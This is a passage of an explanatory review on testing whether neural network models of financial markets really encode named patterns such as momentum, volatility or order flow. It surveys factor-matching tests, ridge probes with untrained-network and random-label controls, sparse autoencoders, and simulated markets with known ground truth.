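A low correlation with every single latent doesn't prove that a pattern is absent either, since a rotation can spread momentum across several coordinates. Bai and Ng proposed a test in 2006 that avoids this problem. It asks whether an observed series G is a linear combination of all the latent factors F:

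G(t) = δ₀ + δ·F(t)

Bai and Ng estimate the factors by principal components from a large panel of series, regress G on them to get fitted values Ĝ, and calculate for every date

τ(t) = (Ĝ(t) − G(t)) / (standard error of Ĝ(t))

If G is an exact combination of the factors, only about 5% of the τ values should lie beyond ±1.96. Few real series are exact combinations, so Bai and Ng also report a noise-to-signal ratio, the variance of G − Ĝ divided by that of Ĝ. Rotating the factors changes neither statistic, because the regression uses all of them. When Bai and Ng applied the tests to share returns, standard factors built from portfolios, such as the return on the market, matched the latent factors much more closely than any single macroeconomic series did.

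The test is harder to apply to neural networks because its standard error comes from the theory of linear factor models with many series, and no equivalent formula exists for a trained network. Researchers could estimate the standard error by retraining the network on resampled data. A 64-dimensional state can also fit an unrelated series by chance. With 1,000 independent observations, 64 unrelated latents explain about 6% of the variance of any series. If the latents and the series all have a persistence of 0.95, the latents explain well over half. Researchers therefore have to fit the regression in one period and test it in a later one.

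A good fit can be uninformative even with unlimited data, as Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken showed in 2010. They looked at models that explain the average returns of 25 portfolios sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Three known factors F account for nearly all the movements of these portfolios, so their returns are roughly R = BF + e, where B contains the exposures and e is a small remainder. Suppose someone proposes three new factors G that are unrelated to e. Then

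Cov(R, G) = B Cov(F, G)

If the matrix Cov(F, G) is invertible, exposures to the new factors G are an invertible linear transformation of exposures to the old factors F. G then explains average returns as well as F does, even if the correlations between G and F are tiny. In finite samples, chance can also produce a high R². In one set of simulations, a three-factor model could need an adjusted R² of 62% for the result to be statistically significant.

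Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken recommend testing on a wider range of assets, such as industry portfolios. Kim and colleagues did this for another part of their model, the factors built from its estimates of analysts' opinions. On the 25 size and book-to-market portfolios, these factors left an average pricing error of at least 0.74% a month, compared with 0.13% for a standard five-factor model. Their errors were also larger than the five-factor model's on portfolios sorted by momentum and by industry.

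A latent that tracks volatility can also match momentum. A match with momentum therefore supports calling the latent "momentum" only if the match remains after the researcher removes the part that volatility can explain.

### A perfect score that came from the labels

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a match that disappeared under controls. Mamba is a type of network that updates a latent state step by step, with a gate that controls how much of each new input enters the state. Roy and colleagues trained a six-layer Mamba on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for 50 large US companies to forecast five-day returns. They then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its hidden states as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

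In an earlier version of the study, these features identified bull, bear and sideways markets with an average F1 score of 1.00 across the three regimes. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found. Information about the regime labels leaked into the features in two ways. The labels came from a hidden Markov model fitted to market returns, volatility and interest rates, data that overlapped with Mamba's inputs. An extra term in the training loss also trained Mamba to classify the regimes.

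Roy and colleagues removed three inputs related to the labels and switched off the extra training. They also tested the features on separate labels built from data that were not among the inputs.

| Method, with leakage controls | F1 on the original labels | F1 on the separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
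| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The trained network barely beats an untrained one, and a simple regression on the raw inputs beats both on the original labels. The perfect score required both sources of leakage; with only one, F1 was about 0.40 or lower. Accuracy alone would have hidden how poorly the trained features recognised some regimes, since they were right on 77.6% of observations with the original labels.

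The perfect result had also passed the usual checks, including randomised labels and tests on later data and on separate crises, because every period contained the same leakage. When Roy and colleagues instead left the Covid recession out of training and used official recession dates as labels, the features had a balanced accuracy of 0.534 and the raw inputs 0.535, where chance is 0.5.

The gate varied by only about 1% between bear and bull markets, although the earlier version described it as having separate layers for detecting crises and following trends. Two detectors of regime changes also failed. Roy and colleagues compared the detectors' alarms with the true dates and with 1,000 shifted copies of those dates. At the main threshold, the first detector was right 2.2% of the time, against 2.1% for the shifted dates.

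A few features do correlate with outside measures of stress, at up to 0.79 with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's index of financial stress and 0.72 with official recession dates. Chance probably doesn't explain the 0.79. Even if the feature and the index both had a daily persistence of 0.99, the 22 years of data would be equivalent to about 55 independent observations. With that many, the largest of the 268 correlations between 67 active features and four outside measures would typically be about 0.4 by chance alone. The correlation with recession dates is based on only two recessions.

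But volatility could explain both. Other features correlate at up to 0.84 with realised volatility, which is one of the inputs and rises in periods of financial stress. Roy and colleagues reach the same conclusion and do not describe the match as a discovery of regimes. Their model also could not forecast returns on new data, so even a genuine regime feature would not have shown that the model could predict prices.

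### Whether the same latent comes back

A match also has to recur when researchers retrain the model from another random starting point, or seed, and on another period. This is hard to check for PRISM-VQ's code 72 because the number is arbitrary, and another training run might give the same group of shares a different number or divide them differently. Kim and Song averaged their forecast scores over five seeds, but a stable forecast score doesn't show that the codes kept their factor profiles. Alouadi and Lehalle also report most scores as averages over five seeds, but their returns for individual factors in crises come from a single seed.

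Mixtures of a model's latents may fit as well as the latents themselves, as in the JEPAs that Ruiz-Morales and colleagues studied. Two runs can therefore reach the same training loss with latents that look unrelated when compared one by one.

*Market-Conditioned JEPA* (2026) uses both repeated seeds and a placebo to check its results. The model learns latent states for individual shares using market-wide information from the same date, while the placebo version receives that information from another date. Across three seeds, the average score for next-day volatility was 0.543 with the correct date and 0.517 with the wrong one. A version that treated each share separately scored 0.512. The variation given for each average was at most 0.012, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gain from using the correct date. This suggests that market information helps the model learn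 about risk, but it doesn't justify giving any latent a particular name.

Researchers can test the name given to a latent by choosing the latent and the pattern in one run, then looking for the same match in other runs, on data not used to make that choice. If they pair latents across runs by correlation, they also need a chance level for the pairing. With 64 latents in each run and 51 effective observations, a latent's best partner would typically have a correlation of about one third even if the runs were unrelated. Researchers can avoid pairing by comparing whole latent spaces. In each run, they regress the pattern on all 64 latents in an early period and measure the fit in a later one. If the fit is good in every run but the matching coordinate changes, the information about the pattern is stable, but the result doesn't support naming any single latent after it.

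Changing the period is a harder test because the market may also have changed. Owoeye describes a suitable check, which rebuilds the network of similar assets in successive blocks of time and counts the links that persist. However, it reports results for only one year and one threshold. For momentum, a fair comparison would also measure the autocorrelation of returns in each period. If a supposed momentum latent disappears while returns still trend, that is evidence against that label, but if the trend has also faded, the label may still be correct.

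## Probes: can the pattern be read from the latent state?

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a named quantity from a network's latent states while the network stays fixed. One example is a regression of a known pattern on all the latent coordinates, fitted in one period and scored in another. Because a probe can combine coordinates, it can find a pattern that a rotation has spread across several of them. But its score means little until we compare it with the score of the same kind of probe fitted to an untrained network's states or to the raw inputs.

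### How a ridge probe works

The most common type is the ridge probe, which takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on many windows of market data. For each window i, record the latent state hᵢ and the true value yᵢ of the quantity of interest, such as the past month's return.
3. Use some of the periods or firms to fit a weight for each latent number.
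4. Predict y for the remaining periods or firms, and compare the predictions with the true values.

The third step chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with more latent numbers than windows could usually fit any target exactly, even a random one. Researchers choose λ using only the data from the third step.

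The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On new data R² can be negative, which means that the probe does worse than the average.

### Why almost any network passes a test for past returns

A linear probe can recover the past return, the obvious target when testing for momentum, even from an untrained layer, because that return is close to a plain sum of the inputs. Suppose the layer turns 20 daily returns into d random weighted sums. If the returns are independent and equally variable, the best linear probe recovers on average d/20 of the variance of the 20-day return, so five sums give an average R² of 0.25. With 20 or more sums, the R² is 1, because 20 random equations are enough to solve for 20 unknowns. A 64-dimensional state like that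 of ARTEMIS is more than large enough for this.

Models that update their state step by step lose old inputs, so their score depends on how long they remember. If a state keeps a fraction a of its old value at each step and adds the new input, its R² for the sum of the last W inputs is

R² = (1 − a^W)² (1 + a) / ((1 − a)W)

The trend number in the two-number model introduced at the start has a = 0.9, so it scores 0.73 on the 20-day return. It would score the same if returns were completely unpredictable, or if the readout used the number to forecast reversals.

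A probe that predicts the next return is a closer test of momentum, which is a relation between past and future returns. But its weights can take either sign, so it can reach the same R² whether rises tend to precede further rises or falls. The researcher also has to check that the probe's forecasts increase with the past return, and that they are more accurate than those of a regression on past returns alone.

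A third possible target is the strength of continuation within the window, measured by the average product of neighbouring returns. If returns are independent and average zero, this product is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of returns, so a linear random layer would score zero. A good score would mean that the state holds more than weighted sums of returns. Over 20 days, however, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.22, far larger than most autocorrelations in real markets, so the probe would mostly be detecting chance patterns in recent returns.

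### Controls and what each one excludes

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Repeats the probe on the same architecture with random weights | The architecture preserves the quantity without any training |
| Probe on inputs | Fits the same probe to the raw inputs, or to simple summaries such as recent volatility | The network makes the quantity no easier to read than it already was |
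| Random labels | Gives each firm or day a random value and probes for it | The probe succeeds by memorising firms or days |
| Split by time | Scores the probe on later days, with a gap so that windows don't overlap | The probe has already seen the same market episode |
| Split by asset | Scores the probe on firms it was not fitted on | The probe recognises individual firms |

The random-label control comes from research on language. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from a language model's states. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They proposed judging a probe by the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one, which they called selectivity.

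A market version would assign each share a random number and test whether the probe can predict it on later days. If it can, the states identify individual shares, and a probe could recover any fixed property of a share in the same way. This also affects probes for momentum, because some shares have higher average returns than others. A probe that identifies those shares can partly predict their past returns even if the state contains no record of recent prices.

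Hajra's *Image-Encoded Financial Time Series as a Testbed for Self-Supervised Learning Paradigms* shows why a split by time is not enough. Hajra turned price histories into images, trained encoders on them with six self-supervised methods, and probed the frozen encoders for the sector of companies in the S&P 500 index and for the level of known return factors. The best method had a slightly better average rank across all the tests than a network trained directly on the labels (2.3 against 2.7). The test images come from later dates than the training images, but largely from the same companies, whose sector labels never change. An encoder that recognises companies could therefore pass the sector test. Hajra lists the supervised network as a ceiling but no untrained network as a floor, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the score the architecture would have achieved without training.

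In *FinRegimeBench*, Han and Qu (2026) compare encoders with simple summaries of market data. They train encoders on one asset class (shares, currencies or cryptocurrencies), freeze them and apply them to another. In their main test, they cluster the encoders' states instead of probing them, and measure how well the clusters agree with regime labels. For the baseline, they cluster the encoder's own inputs, which are 30 summaries of recent volatility and correlation. They drop the first 29 windows of each test period because those windows would share returns with the training period. Some encoders beat the summaries by a modest average margin, but their advantage does not persist from one market period to another.

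### Untrained encoders on a trillion observations

In *Towards Financial World Modeling*, Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) apply the untrained baseline on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Market-1T, contains nearly a trillion one-second observations of US share prices, quotes and trading volume from 2008 to 2025. They trained encoders in 18 ways, all with the same transformer architecture (the type of network behind most language models). Four were supervised, meaning the encoder learned to forecast returns, volatility, spreads or all three. The other 14 were self-supervised.

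They evaluated every method on the same 32 months, spread over the whole period. For each month, they trained the encoder on the previous six months, froze it and fitted ridge probes to forecast each share's return, change in volatility and change in bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) over the next 15 minutes. They used five other months to tune the training settings.

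The score is the rank IC, the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes across shares.

| What the probe reads | Return | Volatility change | Spread change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.0170 | 0.0694 | 0.1692 |
| Best self-supervised encoder | 0.0205 | 0.0721 | 0.1691 |
| Best supervised encoder | 0.0311 | 0.0941 | 0.2517 |
| Raw inputs (best of three versions) | 0.0196 | 0.0709 | 0.1820 |
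| Self-supervised methods that beat the untrained network | 8 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

On returns, the untrained network reaches more than half the score of the best supervised encoder. If forecasts and returns were normally distributed, the supervised probe would pick the better of two random shares about 51.0% of the time, the best self-supervised encoder 50.7%, and the untrained network 50.6%. The self-supervised encoder's score of 0.0205 barely beats a ridge regression on the last 24 steps of the raw inputs, and its lead is partly due to selection, because it is the best of 14. Most of the signal was readable before training began, but a researcher who saw only the 0.0205 could easily have credited self-supervised training with finding it.

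The supervised results are better evidence of learning. The encoder trained on all three targets beats both the untrained network and the raw inputs by a wide margin in every column. But its success on returns doesn't show that it has learned momentum. Safari and Schmidhuber found reversals in futures over minutes to a few hours, and a probe that exploited a similar effect in shares would also have a positive rank IC.

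Training can also make information harder to read. The encoder trained to forecast only returns scored 0.1305 on spreads, well below the untrained network's 0.1692. One reason may be that training compresses the latent states. By one measure, they vary mainly in about 43 directions in the untrained network, but in only 2.8 to 3.7 in the supervised encoders. Training may have discarded the information about spreads, or shrunk it so much that a ridge probe would need very large weights to read it.

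The training target also matters. An encoder trained only on returns scored 0.0272 on returns, while one trained only on volatility scored 0.0197 and one trained only on spreads scored 0.0178, hardly more than the untrained network. A model trained on volatility, as ARTEMIS was on two of its four datasets, may therefore gain little information about future returns.

To measure how much the scores depend on chance in training, Merchant and colleagues also trained encoders from ten random seeds in each of ten months. The month explained 97.2% of the variation in scores for returns, 98.9% for volatility and 99.9% for spreads. A score averaged over five seeds but measured in one period can therefore look precise even though scores in other periods could be very different. But the untrained network's score rises and falls in the same months, so subtracting it month by month removes much of the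 variation.

### Similar forecasts from different latent spaces

The Market-1T study also tests how the latent states are arranged. It takes six firms from three randomly chosen industries in the same month and checks whether states that share a trading day, a firm or an industry lie close together. Another test, on firms left out of the fit, checks whether the states reflect the statistical factors behind the shares' joint movements.

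Probe results depend heavily on the training method. An encoder trained to match different views of the same stock learned to recognise firms by the sizes of their buy and sell quotes. Its states cluster tightly by firm but hardly at all by day. Encoders trained to match different stocks at the same moment capture more about market-wide movements. Across methods, encoders that group states well by firm tend to group them badly by day.

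Among the 18 trained encoders, only the one supervised on all three targets beat the untrained network on every test of latent structure. Merchant and colleagues ranked all 19 encoders, including the untrained one, on forecasting and on latent organisation, and found a correlation of −0.19 between the two rankings. With 19 encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in size to be statistically significant, so the true relation could be moderate in either direction. Even so, good forecasts can't stand in for evidence that an encoder arranges market states in a way an economist would recognise, and clear clusters are no sign that it forecasts well.

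### Order flow in a model that never saw the order book

The clearest positive probe result in finance comes from *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026). Mohl and colleagues trained a version of Mamba, the type of network that Roy and colleagues studied, with 8.2 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next piece of the stream of messages that place, cancel or execute orders for eight large US shares. Every message changes the order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share at each price, but they never gave the model the book itself.

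The main target is order-flow imbalance, a measure of net buying pressure over a stretch of messages. It rises when offers to buy at the best price grow or offers to sell at the best price shrink, and falls in the opposite cases. Economists have found that it drives short-term price moves.

The probe used 2,014 windows of 500 messages each in Google's shares, from January 2026, a month that was not part of the training data. Each layer of the model has a state of 65,536 numbers, so the probe has far more weights than windows. Ridge regression can handle this because its solution can be written as

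w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

where each row of H is one window's state and both H and y have had their averages removed. The matrix in brackets has only 2,014 rows. The penalty also keeps the probe much simpler than its size suggests, and a version that used only 64 combinations of the state numbers did as well.

| Target | Trained model | Trained model, scored only on later days | Untrained model | Order-book snapshot |
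|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance, 500 messages | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Order-flow imbalance, 10 messages | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Realised volatility | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Depth of the book | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

All figures are R² on days not used in the fit. The trained model scores far higher than both the untrained model and a probe on the order book, except on depth, the total size of the orders waiting near the best prices. Depth changes slowly, so a snapshot from about 500 messages earlier predicts it better than the model's state does. The model has information only about the part of the book that recent messages have affected.

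The trained model's longer memory explains much of the gap of 0.59 to 0.01, which otherwise seems to contradict the point that untrained networks preserve sums of their inputs. Mohl and colleagues traced the order-flow signal back to the messages that produced it. In the trained model, four of the eight components of the relevant layer have half-lives of 28 to 66 messages, while none in the untrained model has a half-life above ten. If each message contributed independently and equally to the imbalance over a window of 500 messages, the formula for a fading state would give an R² of at most 0.06 for a half-life of ten messages and 0.38 for a half-life of 66.

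So training did give the model a long memory for order flow. But the untrained model is a weak baseline for this target because its memory is short. A stronger control would be a running total of buy orders minus sell orders, computed directly from the messages with a similarly long half-life. The order-book snapshots can't serve as this control, since a snapshot doesn't record the flow that led to it. If the running total matched the 0.59, the model would have learned to keep a tally. A much lower score for the total would mean the model had also learned which orders mattered, which depends on the best prices in a book it was never given.

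### Other stocks and the next price move

Mohl and colleagues repeated the probe on the other seven training shares and on two that were not in the training data, JPMorgan and Oracle. The R² for order-flow imbalance was between 0.26 and 0.60 for eight of the ten shares and close to zero for Meta and Microsoft. In shares with low scores, a few windows with extreme bursts of orders account for much of the variance, and the probe misses those bursts. When Mohl and colleagues replaced each value with its rank, so that extreme windows no longer dominated, the R² was at least 0.4 for every share.

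The ranks show that the model also records order flow for companies it did not train on. But they obscure a weakness during extreme bursts, when a trader would most want a reliable reading. If researchers refit the probe for each share, a good score shows only that each share's order flow can be read from the latent state, possibly in a different way for each share. To show that one direction in the latent space means "buying pressure" in general, they would need to fit the probe on some shares and score it on others.

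Probes recover much less from the state about what comes next. A probe on the state predicted the price move over the next 25 messages with an R² of about 0.04, similar to the 0.036 for a probe on the visible order book. In windows where the price moved, the state probe predicted the direction correctly 61.2% of the time and the book probe 61.8%. The state probe predicted future order flow slightly better than the book probe, but it explained at most 5% of the variance and none beyond about 100 messages.

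This is the same gap as between past returns and momentum. The model's latent state encodes recent buying pressure well, but the forward probes give little support to the claim that the model has "learned order-flow momentum". A researcher who probed only for recent buying pressure might make that claim.

### Interpretable features in random networks

A probe can detect only the patterns that researchers choose to test for. Sparse autoencoders, such as the one Roy and colleagues applied to Mamba, are meant to split a latent state into features that nobody named in advance. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders also produce readable features from untrained networks.

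Researchers replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. To score each feature, they had a language model read examples of text that activate it and write an explanation, then had a language model use that explanation to judge which words in new examples activate the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. A control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared scored close to chance.

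In random networks, though, most features responded to only one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can describe that information accurately. In a market model, the equivalent might be a feature that responds to large price falls, which are already visible in the input. Similarly, Roy and colleagues found that their trained Mamba's features identified market regimes only slightly better than an untrained Mamba's.

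Other results limit how far the finding extends. Heap and colleagues report a clearer gap between trained and random networks in small models, and cite earlier work that found a gap in single-layer transformers. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess data differ from language data because rare words often match meaningful concepts, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. Nobody knows which case market data resembles, so each market model needs its own untrained baseline.

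In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction could move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. They matched the fully trained ones on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

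In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features under realistic conditions, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the features that were active most often, so a rare market pattern, such as the start of a crash, would be among the easiest to miss.

For a pattern that already has a name, an ordinary probe is usually a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 classification tasks. They added probes on autoencoder features to a set of five standard methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. The autoencoder probe came out best on 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average score on test data. It also didn't help consistently when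 data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, responds to the finding about random transformers by measuring how features affect a model's forecasts rather than how readable they are. The model is a small transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. Making the ten most active features five times as strong changed its forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average, so features can be active most of the time and still have almost no effect on the output.

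### Present, but perhaps unused

Suppose a probe for momentum passes every control: it does better on the trained model's latent state than on an untrained network's or on the raw inputs, fails on random labels, and works on later dates and new firms. Training has then made momentum easier to read from the latent state, but the model's forecast may still not depend on it. In the two-number model, for example, the trend number stays readable even when its readout weight is zero.

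In the order-book model, a linear probe's R² for order-flow imbalance peaks at 0.59 in the third layer, falls to almost nothing in the middle layers and recovers to 0.16 near the end. Three kinds of nonlinear probe showed the same dip, so the middle layers don't appear to hold the quantity in a form that a linear probe would miss. The probe results don't show whether the later layers used the information from the third layer to compute something else or ignored it, so Mohl and colleagues also changed the state directly and measured how the model's predictions responded.

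## Simulated markets in which the true pattern is known

On real market data, researchers can't check whether a probe for momentum is correct, because nobody knows how much momentum the market contained. In a simulated market, the experimenter builds in the pattern and knows its exact strength. Ray's synthetic crash made this kind of check possible, but the ARTEMIS paper doesn't compare the learned drift with the known pattern. Three studies from 2026 do compare latent states with the simulation's ground truth, and one of them includes momentum traders in its simulated market.

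### Finding the momentum traders

In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) built four kinds of simulated order book and trained transformers on the messages they produce. One of these markets has four types of trader. Momentum traders trade in the direction of the price change over the last 50 messages, and mean reverters trade against it. Market makers keep orders standing on both sides of the book, and noise traders act at random. Each episode has a new random mix of the four types. Prices trend more persistently, as measured by the variance ratio, when the mix has a larger share of momentum traders.

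The model receives the public stream of messages but not who sent them. Each message becomes four tokens (its type, price, size and the time since the previous message), and the model is trained only to predict the next token. Acero then froze the model and fitted ridge probes for the simulator's settings, scoring them on separate episodes. The table gives the R² after 512 messages. Its last four rows come from another of the markets, in which each message temporarily makes further messages more likely.

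| Quantity | Trained model | 22 summary statistics | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Share of market makers | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| How many further messages each one triggers | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| How quickly that effect fades | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Rate of messages | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| How quickly orders thin out away from the best price (offset decay) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

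All mixes of traders are equally likely, so the share of momentum traders has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. An R² of 0.92 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 points, compared with 13 for the summary statistics and 15 for the untrained model. Training clearly made this share easier to recover, but a probe recovers the offset decay equally well from random weights.

The trained model's advantage also appears early. After 32 messages, its R² for the share of momentum traders is 0.59, against 0.26 for the baseline. If every message were labeled with its sender's type, and each sender were drawn independently from the mix, the best possible R² after n messages would be n/(n + 4), or 0.89 for 32 messages. The model achieves about two thirds of that without any labels.

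Acero gives no separate score for mean reverters. A model could estimate the shares of momentum traders and market makers well and still confuse mean reverters with noise traders, because the first two shares determine only the combined share of the other two. The published scores support a claim about momentum traders, but they don't show that the model can detect mean reversion.

### Two ways to recognise a momentum trader

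The momentum traders in this market differ from the others in how they place orders as well as in how they react to prices. Momentum traders and mean reverters both trade immediately 40% of the time. Otherwise, momentum traders place an order one tick (the smallest price step) inside the best quote, while mean reverters place theirs at a random distance. A model could therefore estimate the share of momentum traders by counting orders that improve the best price by one tick, without relating any order to the recent price move.

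The result at 32 messages hints that the model uses such clues, because momentum traders respond to the price change over 50 messages and the model has received only 32. But the price change over those 32 is correlated with the full change, so some of the 0.59 could still come from the traders' reaction to prices. A simulator could easily settle this by making both types place their orders in the same way. Only their reaction to the price move would then distinguish them, so a probe that still scored well would be detecting momentum itself.

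### Near-optimal forecasts as evidence of use

To argue that the model uses what the probes find, Acero compares its forecasts with the best possible ones. A Bayes-optimal forecaster knows the rules of the simulator and how likely each setting θ is, but not which setting produced the current episode. After every token it updates the probability of each setting, then averages the forecasts that the settings imply:

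p(next token | past) = ∫ p(next token | past, θ) p(θ | past) dθ

The optimum is the lowest expected loss possible for a forecaster that has to infer θ, the market's settings, from the messages. Loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually occur, measured in nats, where p is the probability the forecaster gave each token. Acero could calculate the optimum exactly in the simplest market, where messages are almost independent. After 512 messages, the model's loss was within about 0.0003 nats per token of the optimum, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A model that ignored the settings could not forecast this well, so Acero treats the match as indirect evidence that the model uses them.

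The evidence is weaker for the momentum market, where nobody can calculate the integral. Acero instead compared the model with an oracle that is given the true mix of traders and the full state of the simulator, and found that the model was worse by 0.011 nats per token. Acero attributes this gap to the unavoidable loss from having to infer what the oracle is given, but the comparison shows only that the model is at most 0.011 nats worse than the Bayes optimum. The gap is small compared with the 0.17 nats by which the model beats a simple forecaster based on the last few tokens.

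However, the measured gap is nearly as large as the estimated benefit of knowing about momentum. Let d be the share of momentum traders minus the share of mean reverters. If the other traders buy and sell equally often, the next order follows the recent price move with probability (1 + d)/2. A forecaster that ignores the move always assigns a probability of ½, which raises its loss by about d²/2 nats per message. The average of d² over all mixes is 0.1, so the average extra loss is about 0.05 nats per message, or 0.013 per token, which is slightly more than the measured gap. This suggests that the model makes some use of the price move, but the estimate is too rough to exclude a model that mostly ignores it. Measuring the loss only on the tokens that reveal whether an order is to buy or sell would be a sharper test.

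Theory gives some reason to expect a good forecaster to track hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from small hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate what an optimal forecaster would believe about the hidden state. They could recover these beliefs from the transformers' latent states with a linear map, but not after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs.

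But the same study shows that a model's latent states can contain information that doesn't affect its next forecast. In one process, several different beliefs lead to the same forecast of the next token, yet the transformer represented them differently. Distances between its latent states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The extra information can help with predicting later tokens.

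Accurate forecasts can also come from the wrong structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits that accurately predicted the planets' positions. When they fine-tuned it on a small dataset to output gravitational forces, those forces followed a nonsensical law that changed with the slice of data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, however, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got transformers to represent Newtonian forces by using continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training inputs and limiting attention to the most recent positions. When the model could attend to a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse to the whole path and extended the curve.

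A model can also succeed in the momentum market in more than one way, by tracking either traders' reactions to prices or their habits in placing orders. The direct test would be to change the latent state along the probe's direction for momentum traders, then check whether the model predicts more buying after a price rise and more selling after a fall. Acero leaves such tests to future work.

### Why one long history may not be enough

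Acero also tested what makes a model learn hidden settings. The experiment used the market in which messages trigger further messages, so it concerns bursts of activity rather than momentum. Every model trained on 400 million tokens, but the number of distinct regimes (simulator settings) in that data varied from 1 to 256.

The model trained on one regime had a loss of 3.57 nats on new regimes. The model trained on 256 regimes had a loss of 1.34, as good as training with a new regime in every episode. The probes also improved with more regimes. Probes for the number of further messages that each message triggers did no better on models trained on 16 or fewer regimes than on an untrained network. The R² of probes for how quickly the effect fades rose from 0.32 to 0.59 as the number of regimes grew, compared with 0.11 for an untrained network.

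A likely reason is that the weights can encode a setting that never changes, so the model doesn't need to infer it from recent messages. The same may apply to a forecaster trained on one market's history. If trends had roughly constant strength throughout that period, the model may not represent that strength in its latent state, even after training on billions of observations and even if its forecasts exploit the trends.

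### Reading volatility from 21 returns

In *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, Huang and Wang (2026) simulated returns with a different hidden state, the logarithm of each asset's current variance (h), which moves in slow cycles. Each return is a normal random number multiplied by exp(h/2). Small transformers read 21 days of returns on six assets and forecast the next day's squared returns. This training doesn't reward learning momentum, but the experiment is relevant because volatility is the most common rival explanation for a supposed momentum latent.

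When the models trained on a loss suited to variances, a linear probe recovered h with an R² of 0.91 from the transformer and 0.90 from a feed-forward network that handles each asset separately. With ordinary squared error, the scores were 0.88 and 0.80. The feed-forward network's scores show that a model can represent volatility without attention or information about other assets.

It may not require much training either. The logarithm of the average squared return over 21 days already estimates h with an error variance of about 0.1, if volatility is roughly constant over the window. If h itself has variance V, the best linear prediction of h from this estimate has an R² of V/(V + 0.1). That is 0.90 when V is 0.9, and 0.29 when V is 0.04. Huang and Wang report the same drop, from 0.90 to 0.29, after reducing the daily persistence of volatility from 0.999999 to 0.9999. Lower persistence narrows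 the range of h, so the score can fall even if the model estimates volatility just as accurately.

These persistence values are also extreme. At 0.999999, a disturbance to volatility takes about 2,750 years of trading to halve, and at 0.9999 it takes 27 years. In real markets, such disturbances typically fade over weeks or months.

Huang and Wang trace most of the transformer's volatility signal to its first two steps, which project the 21 returns linearly and then divide the resulting vector by its length. Together these steps give an R² of 0.89, and either one alone gives about zero. The published formula must be incomplete, because reversing the sign of all 21 returns would reverse the sign of the result but leave volatility unchanged, so a linear probe couldn't recover volatility from it. Adding a constant vector before the division would make this possible, because the constant would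 make up more of the result when returns are small. The code probably includes such a constant. But a random projection with a constant would also let a probe recover volatility, so an untrained network might score well, and the study reports no untrained baseline.

The study goes further than Acero's in testing whether the model uses the volatility information that a probe finds. At each stage of the transformer, Huang and Wang removed the part of the latent state along the probe's direction for volatility, then let the rest of the network run as usual. Removing it just after the division worsened the forecasts most, and probes at later stages could then recover much less. This is more direct evidence that the model uses the information than any probe score. Removing an equally large part in a random direction would show how much of the effect is specific to volatility.

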